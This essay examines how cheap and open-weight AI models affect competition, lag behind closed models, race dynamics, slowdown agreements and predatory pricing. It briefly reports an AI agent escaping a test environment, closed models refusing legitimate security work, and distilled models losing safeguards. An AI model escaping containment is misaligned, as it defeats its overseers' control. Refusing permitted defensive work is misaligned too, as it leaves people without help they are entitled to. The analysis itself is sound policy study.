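The next year may provide a better test of whether distillation is the core of how Chinese developers work. In October, Anthropic said early results showed that its new safeguards left distillers with 90 to 99 per cent less data. If that continues and other American developers do as well, Chinese models that depend on distillation should fall further behind. According to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), Kratsios similarly argued in April that the abilities of distilled models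 might not hold up as detection improved.

### How far behind the followers are

To measure how far open models lag behind closed ones in capability, researchers usually check how much earlier a closed model reached the same score. Most estimates for mid-2026 are between three and eight months.

| Estimate | Comparison | Method | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lambert | K3 and the best American models | Judgement based on test results | 3–5 months, down from 6–9 |
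| Mowshowitz | K3 and the best closed models | Judgement based on tests and users' reports | At least 4 months, probably 6 |
| Unofficial score on Epoch AI's index | K3 and models from OpenAI and Anthropic | Many benchmarks combined into one scale | About 6 months |
| UK AI Security Institute | Open and closed models before K3 | Short cybersecurity tasks | 4–7 months, down from 6–10 a year earlier |
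| UK AI Security Institute | GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 | Long simulated cyberattack | Just under 7 months |
| Ryan Greenblatt, AI safety researcher | K3's base model and Claude models | Mathematics without written reasoning | About 8 months |

Mowshowitz reports the last four figures. The score on Epoch's index is preliminary. Epoch's own average lag for open models, which Mozilla cites, is four months. Just Security puts Chinese models about seven months behind American ones on average since 2023, but it compares countries, so its figure includes closed Chinese models and leaves out open American ones.

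The choice of tasks accounts for part of the difference. Open models do best on short, well-defined programming problems and worse on long tasks. Moonshot also ran K3's benchmarks at maximum effort, so the scores may overstate its performance in everyday use. Greenblatt tries to estimate the quality of the base model alone, where distillation helps less than it does in post-training.

The measured lag also depends on the date of the comparison. If closed models improve steadily, and every four months a new open model matches the closed models of four months earlier, the lag is four months at each release and grows to eight just before the next. The average is six. Lambert estimated K3's lag within days of its announcement, when the gap was smallest.

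The lag is also harder to estimate when few people can use some closed models. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but didn't offer it to the general public. Mowshowitz considers K3 clearly weaker than Mythos Preview, which would put K3 at least three months behind. Developers may also have better models that they haven't announced, so estimates of the lag based on public models could be too low.

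A follower can shorten its lag without narrowing the gap in capability. If the frontier advances by one point a month, a follower nine months behind is nine points short. If the pace rises to one and a half points a month, a follower six months behind is also nine points short. Mowshowitz thinks something like this has happened, because the lag fell while progress sped up.

The estimates suggest that cheap models can bring a newcomer to within a few months of the leaders, close enough to compete for many customers.

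### What wider access means for safety

Developers train closed models to refuse dangerous requests and can monitor how customers use them. Someone who downloads a model can train it not to refuse, and can run it without the developer monitoring its use. A distilled model, which is trained on another model's answers, can also lack the original's safeguards. Anthropic says that Claude's safeguards do not carry over to distilled models, and that such models can gain dangerous abilities in biology or cybersecurity even if the answers contain little about either subject.

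K3 may not have needed much modification. Mowshowitz cites users who found no safeguards against misuse in biology or cybersecurity, although one of them found K3 worse than Grok 4.5 on most of his security tests. Mowshowitz estimated about a 10 per cent chance that people would regret K3's release and about a 2 per cent chance that releasing it was a rather serious mistake.

People misuse closed models too. Anthropic's September report describes Russian-speaking spies who used Claude in operations against more than 20 organisations. It also says individuals carried out attacks that would have needed many skilled people a year earlier. But Anthropic could see what these users were doing, ban them and inform the authorities. The developer of an open model has no record of what people do with it on their own computers.

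Wider access also helps defenders. Closed models sometimes refuse legitimate security work because they can't distinguish it from an attack, and Mowshowitz mentions a report that K3 completed a defensive task that Sol and Fable had refused. Lambert warns that if the United States restricted open models, attackers elsewhere could still use them, while Americans would have only models that refuse many security tasks. AI researchers also need models they can modify. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House technology adviser, said in Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* that losing access to all Chinese models would be a big problem for research.

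Lambert wants more organisations to have a say in AI partly for safety reasons, because he thinks any single company might fail to control it. If there are more developers, they may feel rushed and put less effort into safety, but each would have less power.

These benefits and risks depend partly on how long open models lag behind the best closed ones. If closed models can find a new kind of software flaw six months before open ones, and companies take three months to fix it, most companies will be safe by the time attackers have an open model that can find it. But a six-month lag helps little against a new virus if a vaccine takes a year or more to develop and distribute. Lambert thinks even an open release of Claude Mythos would have done relatively little harm in July 2026. He expects later models to be more dangerous, though, so he still wants the best ones to stay closed for several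 months before similar open models appear.

### The July letter and Amodei's reply

In July 2026, the Trump administration defended open weights while accusing Moonshot of copying Claude, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). But reports also suggested that some officials wanted to ban American companies from using Chinese open models. The open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, dated 24 July, was a response to this. Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI signed it that month, and by early August it had 235 signatories, including Amazon and the Linux Foundation.

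The letter argues that closed models are not inherently safe, because they can be breached or misused, or can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect. If society relies on a few of them, each becomes a single point of failure. Publishing the weights lets many researchers examine a model, find its weaknesses and develop safeguards. The letter also defends distillation as a widely used way to improve and test models, and asks policymakers not to confuse it with theft.

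Anthropic didn't sign the letter, but three days later it published a reply by Amodei. He wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open weights, and he called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He agreed with the letter that they widen access, give customers more control and strengthen competition, at least for some uses. He also agreed that targeted legal and commercial measures were the right response to distillation.

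Amodei worries most that an authoritarian government might build more powerful AI than the United States and use it for military dominance or repression. Such a government might train its most dangerous model in secret, so it makes little difference whether Chinese companies publish theirs. He also worries about cyberattacks, biological attacks and models that do not behave as intended. For these risks, he thinks open-weight models may be more dangerous than closed ones, because developers can hardly monitor or withdraw them once they are released. But banning American businesses from using them would not help, since those businesses are unlikely to be the attackers.

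He proposed three measures instead:

- The United States should stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China and crack down on smuggling.
- It should act against industrial-scale distillation, which he thinks can bring Chinese models within a few months of American ones but not past them.
- Governments should require safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, and China would have to take part for this to work.

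The main disagreement is about whether openness helps defenders more than attackers. The letter claims that openness makes safeguards easier to develop, while Amodei thinks the opposite is at least as likely. In biology, for example, he says an attacker with a capable model might quickly turn a virus into a weapon, but defending a population would take years even in the best case. The letter's argument is more convincing for software, where the person who finds a flaw can often help to fix it. Amodei wants models tested before release to settle such questions, and says the tests may show that developers can make open models safe enough.

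Both sides have money at stake. Anthropic sells closed models, while Microsoft, Nvidia and Amazon sell chips and computing. David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, has warned that scrutiny of open models could become regulatory capture, in which established companies use safety rules to keep out competitors. Amodei acknowledges that a ban would protect American AI companies but says protecting them has never been his goal.

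Even a rule that required the same tests for all models would probably be harder for open models to meet. Testers could give a closed model credit for its monitoring and refusals, but they would have to assume that some users of an open model would remove its safeguards. If an open model failed, its developer could still sell access through an API at a low price, but newcomers would no longer get the weights.

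## Motives other than profit, safety effort and agreements to slow down

The argument that cheap models slow escalation depends on developers investing less when they expect to earn less. Some developers have reasons other than profit to build powerful AI, and some have backers who will fund it at a loss. A rival with a cheap model that is nearly as capable can still affect these developers, because a developer that fears being overtaken may spend less time on safety and find it harder to agree to slow down.

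### A prize larger than sales

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses the term recursive self-improvement to mean an AI system designing and developing its own successor without human help. According to Anthropic's prospectus, progress towards this is the core of the company's plan. For a developer with such a plan, a better model brings in sales and also improves the developer's chance of achieving recursive self-improvement first.

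Suppose a new model costs $5 billion and adds $6 billion to sales, or $4 billion if it has a cheap rival. On sales alone, the rival makes the model unprofitable. But suppose the model also raises the developer's chance of being first to self-improving AI by one percentage point, and the developer values being first at $500 billion. That increase is worth another $5 billion, so the developer will build the model despite the rival. The rival would change the decision only if it also reduced the value of being first to less than $100 billion.

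Whether low-cost followers reduce the value of being first depends on how fast AI would improve itself. At the current pace, a follower six months behind soon matches the winner's present capabilities, so being first is worth about six months of high profits. If self-improvement is much faster, a six-month head start might give the winner a lead that nobody can close.

Anthropic warns in its amended filing, which 凤凰网's *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026) translates in part, that models may improve faster than the company can develop safeguards. It also admits that its own research once sped up greatly without the company noticing until later. Anthropic says it does not intend to let Claude design frontier models without effective human oversight, even if that becomes possible. The article adds that sceptics may read such passages as advertising, since a prospectus also promotes the company.

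A company driven by strong beliefs still has to pay for chips, but Anthropic had roughly $250 billion after its share sale. Mowshowitz expects its founders to control the company indefinitely through a special class of shares, so investors disappointed by thin margins could not easily make it stop. They could only refuse to provide more money once that sum runs out.

### Backers who can afford losses

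Meta earns almost all its revenue from advertising, and cheap language models do little to threaten that revenue. In September 2025 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that being too slow to reach superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, was a greater risk.

DeepSeek began with money from High-Flyer, a hedge fund co-founded by Liang Wenfeng. Liang told Waves in 2024 that he saw publishing models as more a cultural act than a commercial one, and that it earned the company respect. Low prices for AI would not have discouraged a developer with that attitude and funding. But DeepSeek has since raised more than $7 billion from investors, perhaps because staying near the frontier had come to cost more than one hedge fund wanted to spend.

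Motives other than profit can also slow a developer down. OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 after an AI agent escaped from a test environment. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that the company said the competitive disadvantage was real.

### Governments that think they can catch up

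One reader of Taylor's post argued that open models could weaken companies' profit motive while strengthening governments' motive to compete. Taylor asked whether a government's goals would differ from a company's. The reader answered that a government might believe that the first country to get far enough ahead could dominate all the others economically, culturally and militarily.

For example, suppose a government values staying in the race at $1 trillion, and a programme to do so costs $50 billion. If the government thinks the programme has a 1 per cent chance of success, the expected benefit is $10 billion and it won't start the programme. If an open model gives its researchers a better starting point and raises the chance to 10 per cent, the expected benefit is $100 billion and it will, whatever happens to the price of AI services.

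India provides some of the clearest evidence of this reasoning. On 30 January 2025, ten days after DeepSeek released R1, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced that the country would develop its own large language model. He pointed out that DeepSeek had trained its model on about 2,000 chips, while India's programme had about 15,000 high-end chips. The government had already approved that programme and its budget of about $1.25 billion in March 2024, so R1 may have affected how India spent the money more than how much it spent. That budget is also far too small to fund a frontier developer.

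The evidence from China is weaker. The government had already set a goal in 2017 of leading the world in AI by 2030, and it set up a 60 billion yuan AI investment fund three days before R1 appeared. In March 2025 it announced a much larger fund, intended to attract about 1 trillion yuan over 20 years, but this also covers fields such as quantum technology and hydrogen energy. Its main AI policy of that year, AI Plus, set targets for how widely people and businesses use AI, and focused more on spreading that use than on building the most powerful model.

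Shao and Graylin (2026) argue in *Has the AI race shifted* that private Chinese companies released open models in response to American export controls, not as part of a grand strategy. The controls left the companies short of chips, so they designed efficient models and published the weights. Researchers elsewhere then helped improve the models, and foreign cloud companies paid for many of the chips that run them. If they are right, cheap Chinese models are poor evidence that the Chinese state is racing.

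The American government treated R1 as a challenge from a rival. President Trump called it a wake-up call for American industry, and in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, subtitled "Winning the Race", his administration promised to remove regulations and encourage American open models. R1 gave American politicians another argument for speed, but there is little sign that it led the government to spend much more on frontier training, which private companies continued to fund. The $500 billion Stargate data-centre project, which Trump announced the day after R1's release, was also private and had been planned earlier.

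### A race in which safety costs time

*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, presents the best-known model of how competition affects safety. In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and *μ* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

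A team values winning safely at 1, a rival's safe win at 1 − *e*, and a disaster at 0, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If all *n* teams choose the same safety level *s*, each wins with probability 1/*n*. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount *x* raises its chance of winning by *x*/*μ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *es*, so the team's expected gain is *esx*/*μ*. But it also makes its own AI more dangerous in the cases where it would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by *x*/*n*. The gain and loss are equal when *s* = *μ*/(*ne*), and at that level no team gains by changing its safety level. If the formula gives more than 1, every team chooses full safety.

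If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses *s* = *c*/(*ne* − *e* + 1), again up to a maximum of 1, so more capable teams are safer. If everyone knows everyone's capability, only the leader's advantage over the second team, *Δ*, matters. To overtake a leader with safety *s*, the second team would have to reduce its own safety to just below *s* − *Δ*. If it accepts defeat, it gets (1 − *e*)*s*. The leader can therefore raise its safety to *Δ*/*e* before the second team has a reason to overtake it.

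When *μ* = 2, the range of capability is twice the penalty for full safety, and these formulas give the following probabilities of disaster.

| Teams | Enmity | Teams know no capabilities | Teams know their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0% | 25% | 32% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 1 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
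| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams and more enmity increase the danger. More knowledge of teams' capabilities can also increase it, which surprised Armstrong and colleagues, but the effect depends on the values chosen. With two teams, an enmity of 0.5 and *μ* = 1, knowledge lowers the risk, from 56 per cent if teams know only their own capability to 42 per cent if they know everyone's.

### Applying the race to cheap models

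Low-cost models can increase the risk in this race by narrowing the gap between the leader and its closest rival. If the leader is 0.5 ahead and enmity is 1, it chooses a safety level of 0.5. If the rival uses published weights and methods to halve that gap, the leader lowers its safety level to 0.25 and the probability of disaster rises from 50 to 75 per cent.

An extra team increases the risk in this way only if it could plausibly win. A company such as Cursor, which adapts an open model for its own customers, is not in this race. Moonshot comes much closer to counting as an extra team. When capabilities are public, even a serious developer in third place has no effect on the risk.

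Cheap models could also reduce the risk by lowering enmity. Losing matters less to teams that can soon buy or download something nearly as good as the winner's AI, so they have less reason to take risks to win. In the table, five teams with an enmity of 0.5 are safer than three with an enmity of 1. The effect is weaker between hostile states. Amodei's fear that an authoritarian government might win is an example of high enmity, and cheap access to that government's AI would do little to relieve it.

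Anthropic's policy suggests that close rivals affect safety decisions. Earlier in 2026 it gave up a pledge to withhold powerful models, and said it would no longer withhold them if rivals were about to match them. Close rivals also affect safety in the race model, where a leader with no advantage over the second team chooses no safety.

### Later models

*Racing to the Precipice* models a race with one winner, in which each developer makes one decision about safety. In *To Regulate or Not* (2020), The Anh Han and colleagues studied a race with many rounds, in which developers imitate strategies that do well. Developers that ignore safety tend to win if the race can be won quickly, but in a long race setbacks from unsafe work have time to accumulate, and caution can be the better strategy. They also found conditions in which society would benefit from more risk-taking. Since the length of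 the race matters, cheap models might affect safety differently in a two-year race than in a twenty-year one.

In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023), Mckay Jensen, Nicholas Emery-Xu and Robert Trager describe a theoretical model in which developers divide their spending between performance and safety. When all developers are alike, cheaper computing reduces safety if extra resources improve performance faster than safety, and increases it if they improve safety faster. A low-cost AI model is a similar input, since developers can use it to prepare training data or to test other models for dangerous behaviour. Whether it improves performance or safety more is an empirical question.

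The same paper found that a large enough subsidy to one developer can make the risk of disaster as small as desired, because that developer no longer needs to hurry. Low-cost AI models that anyone can build on have roughly the opposite effect, since they help followers most. But a dominant developer would have a lot of power, and these models of competition don't include that as a danger.

### When customers pay for safety

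Safety can also help a developer compete. In Tsoy's analysis, the provider's customers are competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use its model as a chatbot. If the chatbot gives bad legal advice or insults someone, the agency pays for the damage. The provider and the agencies can each reduce such accidents by collecting more safety training data. Agencies will pay a higher fee for a safer model, so the provider profits from safety even though it bears none of the cost of accidents.

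Competition leads each agency to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit, because having fewer accidents lowers its costs and lets it take business from the others. But competition also reduces the agencies' profits, which reduces how much they can gain from safety work.

An appendix finds that open-weight models lower the provider's fee by giving agencies a better fallback, but don't change how much either side invests in safety. For example, suppose ten agencies each gain $3 million from using the provider's model, and the provider receives half of the total gain, $15 million after running costs. If an open model would give each agency $2 million, the provider's model is worth only $1 million more to each agency, and the provider's income falls to $5 million. Now suppose extra safety work would save each agency $0.2 million. The provider would receive half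 of the total saving, $1 million, with or without the open model. As in Taylor's calculation, the alternative affects the provider's income but not its gain from an improvement.

The result applies to agencies that stay with the provider. Tsoy adds that the combined level of safety is generally lower in the open-weight case, because agencies no longer benefit from the provider's safety work. If an agency would collect 100 units of safety data on its own and the provider's work is worth 150, the agency gets 150 with the closed model but only its own 100 with the open one.

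The provider must also earn enough to stay in business. If its safety work costs $4 million, it still makes a profit on an income of $5 million. But if the open model gave each agency a benefit worth $2.4 million, the provider's income would fall to $3 million, and it would leave the market and stop its safety work.

The analysis assumes that the agencies are alike, that AI doesn't let one of them drive out the others, and that extra safety work doesn't make the model less useful. It also assumes that safety work costs money but doesn't delay a release, and it excludes catastrophic risks. The result is therefore most relevant to ordinary faults that annoy customers. A travel agency may be satisfied with an AI that could help someone make a biological weapon, and would pay nothing extra to prevent that misuse. For such dangers, the assumption in *Racing to the Precipice* that safety only slows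 a developer down is closer to the truth.

### The 2026 proposals

If competition leaves too little time for safety, developers could agree to slow down together. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve, and developers would have to show they had adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman argued that shared rules would keep cautious developers from being left behind. Constantin points out that they didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a developer that broke the rules.

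They suggested measuring progress by perplexity, which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed a week earlier (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A model that typically gives the correct next token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss.

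Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss figures and offered to work on shared measures. He called loss an excellent research tool but thought it had drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, which developers use to teach models skills such as writing code and solving science problems. A developer could therefore make its models more capable while staying within a limit on loss.

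Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates that open reasoning models with the same perplexity improve 52 per cent as fast as the best open models, with a plausible range of 35 to 75 per cent. If closed models behave similarly, a limit on perplexity would only about halve the speed of progress.

An agreement to slow down might also fail to hold back developers that don't join. Suppose the leaders improve by 10 points a year and an outsider is six months, or 5 points, behind. If the agreement slows the leaders to 5.2 points a year and the outsider continues at 10, the outsider catches up in about a year. Catching up would take longer if the outsider depends on the leaders' methods and outputs, and it might then be unable to overtake them.

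Pachocki acknowledged that publishing the figures gives competitors a clearer view of OpenAI's position (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). *Racing to the Precipice* finds that this kind of knowledge often makes a race more dangerous. But developers can't enforce a limit without measuring who has reached it, so the risk may be worth taking if an agreement follows.

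### What cheap rivals do to an agreement

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield argued that developers cooperate more readily if they lose little when others break an agreement and gain little by breaking it themselves. Competition from low-cost models can increase those losses and reduce those gains.

Taylor's example can illustrate the losses. A company with 1 million customers has a $10 model and a finished $12 upgrade, but it delays the upgrade for safety for the first 100 of 300 days.

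| Free model's daily value | Revenue without the delay | Revenue with the delay | Cost of the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4 | $2.4 billion | $2.2 billion | $0.2 billion |
| $11, and all customers return | $0.3 billion | $0.2 billion | $0.1 billion |
| $11, and half return | $0.3 billion | $0.1 billion | $0.2 billion |

If the free model is worth $4, customers stay during the delay and the company loses 8 per cent of its revenue. If it is worth $11, they all leave for 100 days, and the company loses a third of its revenue if they all come back and two thirds if only half do. The loss in dollars is no larger than in the $4 case, but a company with large computing bills might not survive it. If the free model came to be worth $12 during the delay, the upgrade would earn nothing.

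A smaller prize also gives a developer less to gain by breaking an agreement to slow down. Suppose that breaking it would raise the developer's chance of winning from 50 to 70 per cent and the risk of a catastrophe by 5 percentage points. If the developer values avoiding a catastrophe at $1 trillion, the extra risk is equivalent to losing $50 billion. With a prize of $600 billion, the better chance of winning is worth $120 billion, so the developer will break the agreement. With a prize of $200 billion, the better chance is worth only $40 billion, so the developer will keep to it. If followers with low-cost models reduce the prize that much, they make restraint easier to accept.

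That argument works for commercial prizes, but less well for a developer or government that expects self-improving AI to give the winner a permanent lead, because a cheap model that arrives months later does little to reduce the value of that lead. Restraint by these developers and governments also matters most.

Cheap models also increase the number of developers that have to agree to a slowdown. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic supports a pause only if several well-resourced developers near the frontier, in more than one country, stop under the same conditions. According to the news site Parameter, the company added that a slowdown could increase risk if it let less careful competitors catch up. If each developer has an independent 90 per cent chance of keeping an agreement, the chance that all of them keep it is 73 per cent with three developers and 43 per cent with eight.

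A limit on capability is easier to extend to more developers than a pause that begins on a fixed date, because developers below the limit can keep working and don't have to sign until they approach it. Open models also make part of checking compliance easier, since anyone can measure the perplexity of a published base model, although by then it is too late to recall the copies.

Shao and Graylin think the spread of open models gives the United States and China a reason to cooperate, because both governments want to keep criminals and terrorists from misusing them. That shared interest could produce common safety tests. It is less likely to persuade either government not to build the most powerful AI, because there each may fear the other more than it fears terrorists.

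## Whether a developer can slow its rivals by undercutting them

A developer that wants AI to advance more slowly, but can't get its rivals to agree to a limit, could try to slow them by selling a capable model cheaply or giving it away. Lambert welcomes the delay he expects open models to cause. To cause such a delay deliberately, a developer would have to take revenue that its rivals need for research and keep its price low long enough to matter. It would also have to avoid advancing the frontier itself or helping others do so.

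### Taking revenue from rivals

A cheap model can cost rivals far more revenue than it earns its developer. Kharazian (2026), in *Addressing myths on business AI spend*, reports that open models account for 1 per cent of AI spending by Ramp's business customers, not counting companies that run the models themselves. He compares open models to low-cost airlines, which limit larger airlines' prices by much more than their market share would suggest.

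Suppose the leading developers have revenue of $100 billion a year at a gross margin of 60 per cent, and a cheap model makes them cut prices by 20 per cent. If customers respond by using 25 per cent more, revenue stays the same. But running costs rise from $40 billion to $50 billion, so gross profit falls from $60 billion to $50 billion. This could happen even if the sellers of the cheap model took in only $1 billion.

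Rivals can lose profit this way without losing customers. Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* found that Chinese models had not visibly reduced the number of businesses paying OpenAI or Anthropic by July 2026, the month OpenAI began its large price cuts. Kharazian thinks American developers have since fended off the Chinese models by selling very competitive frontier models at low prices.

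Lower profits don't necessarily change a rival's research plans. In Taylor's calculation, a free model reduces a rival's gain from upgrading only if the free model is better than the one the rival already sells. Otherwise, undercutting can slow the rival only if the rival runs short of money, which depends on how long investors expect the low prices to last.

Suppose a rival makes a profit of $10 billion a year and investors value it at 20 times that, or $200 billion. If they expect a price war to halve its profit for one year, it loses $5 billion of its value, or 2.5 per cent. If they expect the lower profit to be permanent, it loses $100 billion. The developer of a closed model can raise its price later, so investors may treat a cut as temporary. A developer cannot recall published weights, so releasing them is a more convincing threat, although each open model matters less as better ones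 appear.

### Surviving on thin margins

In a price war between closed models, the undercutter also loses money it could have spent on its own research. If two developers each spend 40 cents to run a task and the price falls from $1 to 50 cents, each keeps 10 cents instead of 60. The one with more cash can hold out longer. DeepSeek recently raised more than $7 billion, while Anthropic had more than $130 billion even before its share sale. DeepSeek could hardly outlast Anthropic unless its running costs were much lower.

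Releasing the weights openly avoids part of this problem, because independent hosts pay the running costs and would keep the model cheap even if its developer went bankrupt. But the developer still has to pay for a successor, and without one the pressure on rivals fades within months.

The developer's owners must also accept low profits. Anthropic's outside shareholders could do little to object, because the founders' special shares carry 50.1 per cent of the votes on most shareholder matters, according to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The company is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh shareholders' financial interests against its public purpose and the interests of people its work affects.

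### Leaving the frontier where it is

Work that makes a model cheaper can also make it more capable. OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026), by its finance chief Sarah Friar, gives an example from ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning in unfamiliar games. OpenAI left GPT-5.6 Sol itself unchanged but improved how the software around it retained earlier reasoning and managed context. Sol's score on the public tasks rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens.

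Efficiency also frees chips for research. Suppose a developer uses 60 of every 100 chips to serve customers and 40 for research. If serving the same customers takes a fifth fewer chips, the developer can move 12 chips to research, which then has 30 per cent more computing power. It may need those chips to serve new customers instead, but those customers bring in revenue. Friar describes a cycle in which cheaper and better models attract more use, and the revenue helps to pay for the next generation of research. OpenAI therefore expects low prices to speed up its own work.

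An undercutter could try to stay a few months behind the frontier by copying efficient methods that others have published. If it fell much further behind, its models would no longer compete with its rivals' best, so it would have to keep training models nearly as good as theirs. Those rivals would then have another competitor close behind them. In *Racing to the Precipice*, a leader with a smaller advantage puts less effort into safety. Undercutting could therefore reduce rivals' spending and still make them less careful about safety.

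### Keeping methods from followers

Releasing open weights holds prices down most reliably, but it also helps new competitors most, because they can build on the model itself, whereas a cheap closed model gives them only its answers.

Suppose an open release of a model's weights leads three top developers to each cut a $20 billion research budget by 10 per cent, a total cut of $6 billion. If the same release leads two newcomers to spend $4 billion each, total research spending rises by $2 billion. The frontier might still advance more slowly, since newcomers spend much of their money on catching up. But if one of them succeeds, the developer that released the weights will have created another rival to slow.

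Other developers may also respond with open models. James Landay, a computer scientist at Stanford, told Scientific American that competition from Chinese developers and smaller American ones would put more pressure on the leading companies to publish more capable models (*China's open AI strategy is changing the race*).

### Giving away what others sell

Companies can have ordinary commercial reasons to make models cheap. Two products are complements if customers use them together, like printers and ink. A company that sells one benefits when the other becomes a cheap commodity, and Stout calls driving down the other product's price a familiar strategy in technology.

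Suppose a customer will pay up to $10 for a job that needs both a model and computing power. If the model costs $4, the customer will pay at most $6 for the computing. If the model is free, the seller of computing can charge up to $10. That seller gains $4 at the model developer's expense, even if it doesn't want to slow anyone's research.

Nvidia's chip business helps explain why it publishes its Nemotron models, since every company that runs an open model needs chips. But OpenAI and Anthropic also create a great deal of demand for chips, so Nvidia would lose sales if cheap models made them cut their spending sharply. Nvidia benefits from having more developers and users, so its interest is almost the opposite of slowing the industry.

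Meta, which earns most of its money from advertising, gave a similar reason for publishing Llama. *Competing for the Future of AI* (Jamison and Yu, 2026) quotes the company's 2024 statement that "selling access to AI models isn't our business model". Zuckerberg also wanted to avoid depending on a competitor's closed technology in the way that Meta's phone apps depend on Apple.

Moonshot AI and DeepSeek do sell access to their models, so this explanation fits them less well. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Scientific American that publishing weights helps a developer that is short of chips, because other companies can use their own hardware to serve customers the developer couldn't. Moonshot can still sell subscriptions and API access. Alibaba's cloud business benefits when more people use its models.

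OpenAI depends more on selling models than any of these companies does, and it published much less. Its gpt-oss models competed with DeepSeek's for users who wanted open weights, while customers who needed OpenAI's best model still had to pay for it. Altman also said he wanted the world to build on open AI technology from the United States.

### What openness costs and returns

Jamison and Yu, economists at the University of Florida, tried to measure what developers gain from openness. They studied 95 open models from Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba and OpenAI, using data from July 2023 to October 2025. They scored each model's openness on six aspects, including its licence and training data, and counted how many outside developers built on it each month.

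Openness did more to attract developers to weaker models than to stronger ones. Jamison and Yu estimate that replacing a restrictive licence with a standard open one would raise a typical model's adoption by about 39 per cent but lower that of the most capable model in the data by about 16 per cent. They suggest that the best models are too large for most developers to run themselves, so being allowed to modify them is worth less.

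To estimate the payoff, the researchers assumed that each company opens its models until the cost of opening them further equals the benefit. Immediate benefits covered less than half of the cost, and only Alibaba had a clear short-run benefit. The researchers attribute most of the remaining benefit to better models later, because outside developers find faults and produce training data that the company can use in its next model. An extra 100 developers was associated with an increase of about 0.05 in the next model's score, on a scale where the best open model scored 0.575.

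These results are tentative. The estimate of how much outside developers improve the next model is based on 62 pairs of successive models and is only weakly significant. Jamison and Yu also inferred the costs of openness from the companies' choices, since they couldn't observe them. Their analysis leaves out competition with closed models, so it can't separate the benefit of better future models from any benefit from weakening OpenAI or Anthropic.

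They also find that companies open their models less as they approach the frontier, where a closed model can earn more. Meta's decision to release Muse Spark in 2026 without its weights fits this pattern. A company trying to lead has more to lose by giving its best work to competitors, even if it doesn't depend on selling API access. Safety may have been another reason, since Zuckerberg wrote in July 2025 that superintelligence would bring new risks and that Meta would have to be careful about what it published. Meta hasn't given up open models altogether, and Kharazian names it and Amazon among the American companies now bringing them to market.

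### Predatory pricing

A developer that sells at a loss to weaken its rivals might break competition law. In the United States, a company that sues over predatory pricing must show that the price was below the seller's costs and that the seller had a realistic prospect of recovering its losses by charging more later. The Supreme Court set out this test in *Brooke Group* in 1993. European courts don't require proof that the seller could recover its losses.

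Whether a low price is predatory depends on which costs count. If running a task costs 15 cents and research adds another 40 cents, a price of 20 cents covers the running cost but not the research. Courts usually look at costs that rise with each sale, so they might not consider this price predatory. A free download is even harder to judge, because each extra copy costs the developer almost nothing.

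Stout argues that a developer that gives away its model's weights has no plausible way to recover its losses, because it is hard to see how it could later raise prices enough. Even if every rival went out of business, other companies could still sell access to the free model. Suppose they charge $1 per task, and the developer's next model costs $1 per task to run and is worth 20 cents more per task to customers. The developer would earn at most 20 cents per task, so it would have to sell at least 5 billion tasks to recover a $1 billion loss.

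A closed developer has a better chance, because it can raise its price once rivals have left. It would still have to stop new competitors, or old ones with capable models, from taking its customers.

The American test for predatory pricing probably wouldn't cover a developer whose only aim was to slow AI. If that developer had no prospect of recovering its losses, its prices wouldn't be legally predatory, however much they hurt its rivals. Stout says a complaint about Chinese models belongs in trade law, which lets a government act against goods that a foreign company sells below cost. He adds that the complainant would have to show underpricing and harm, and he doubts that a case based on free models would succeed.

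### OpenAI against Anthropic

The contest between OpenAI and Anthropic in the autumn of 2026 shows how a well-funded developer responds when a rival undercuts it. *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (Axios, 2026) reported that in April 34.4 per cent of businesses on Ramp paid Anthropic and 32.3 per cent paid OpenAI, the first time Anthropic had led. In June, *OpenAI could cut ChatGPT prices to win you over from Claude* (Bonggolto, 2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI was considering steep price cuts to win back business customers before Anthropic could make similar cuts.

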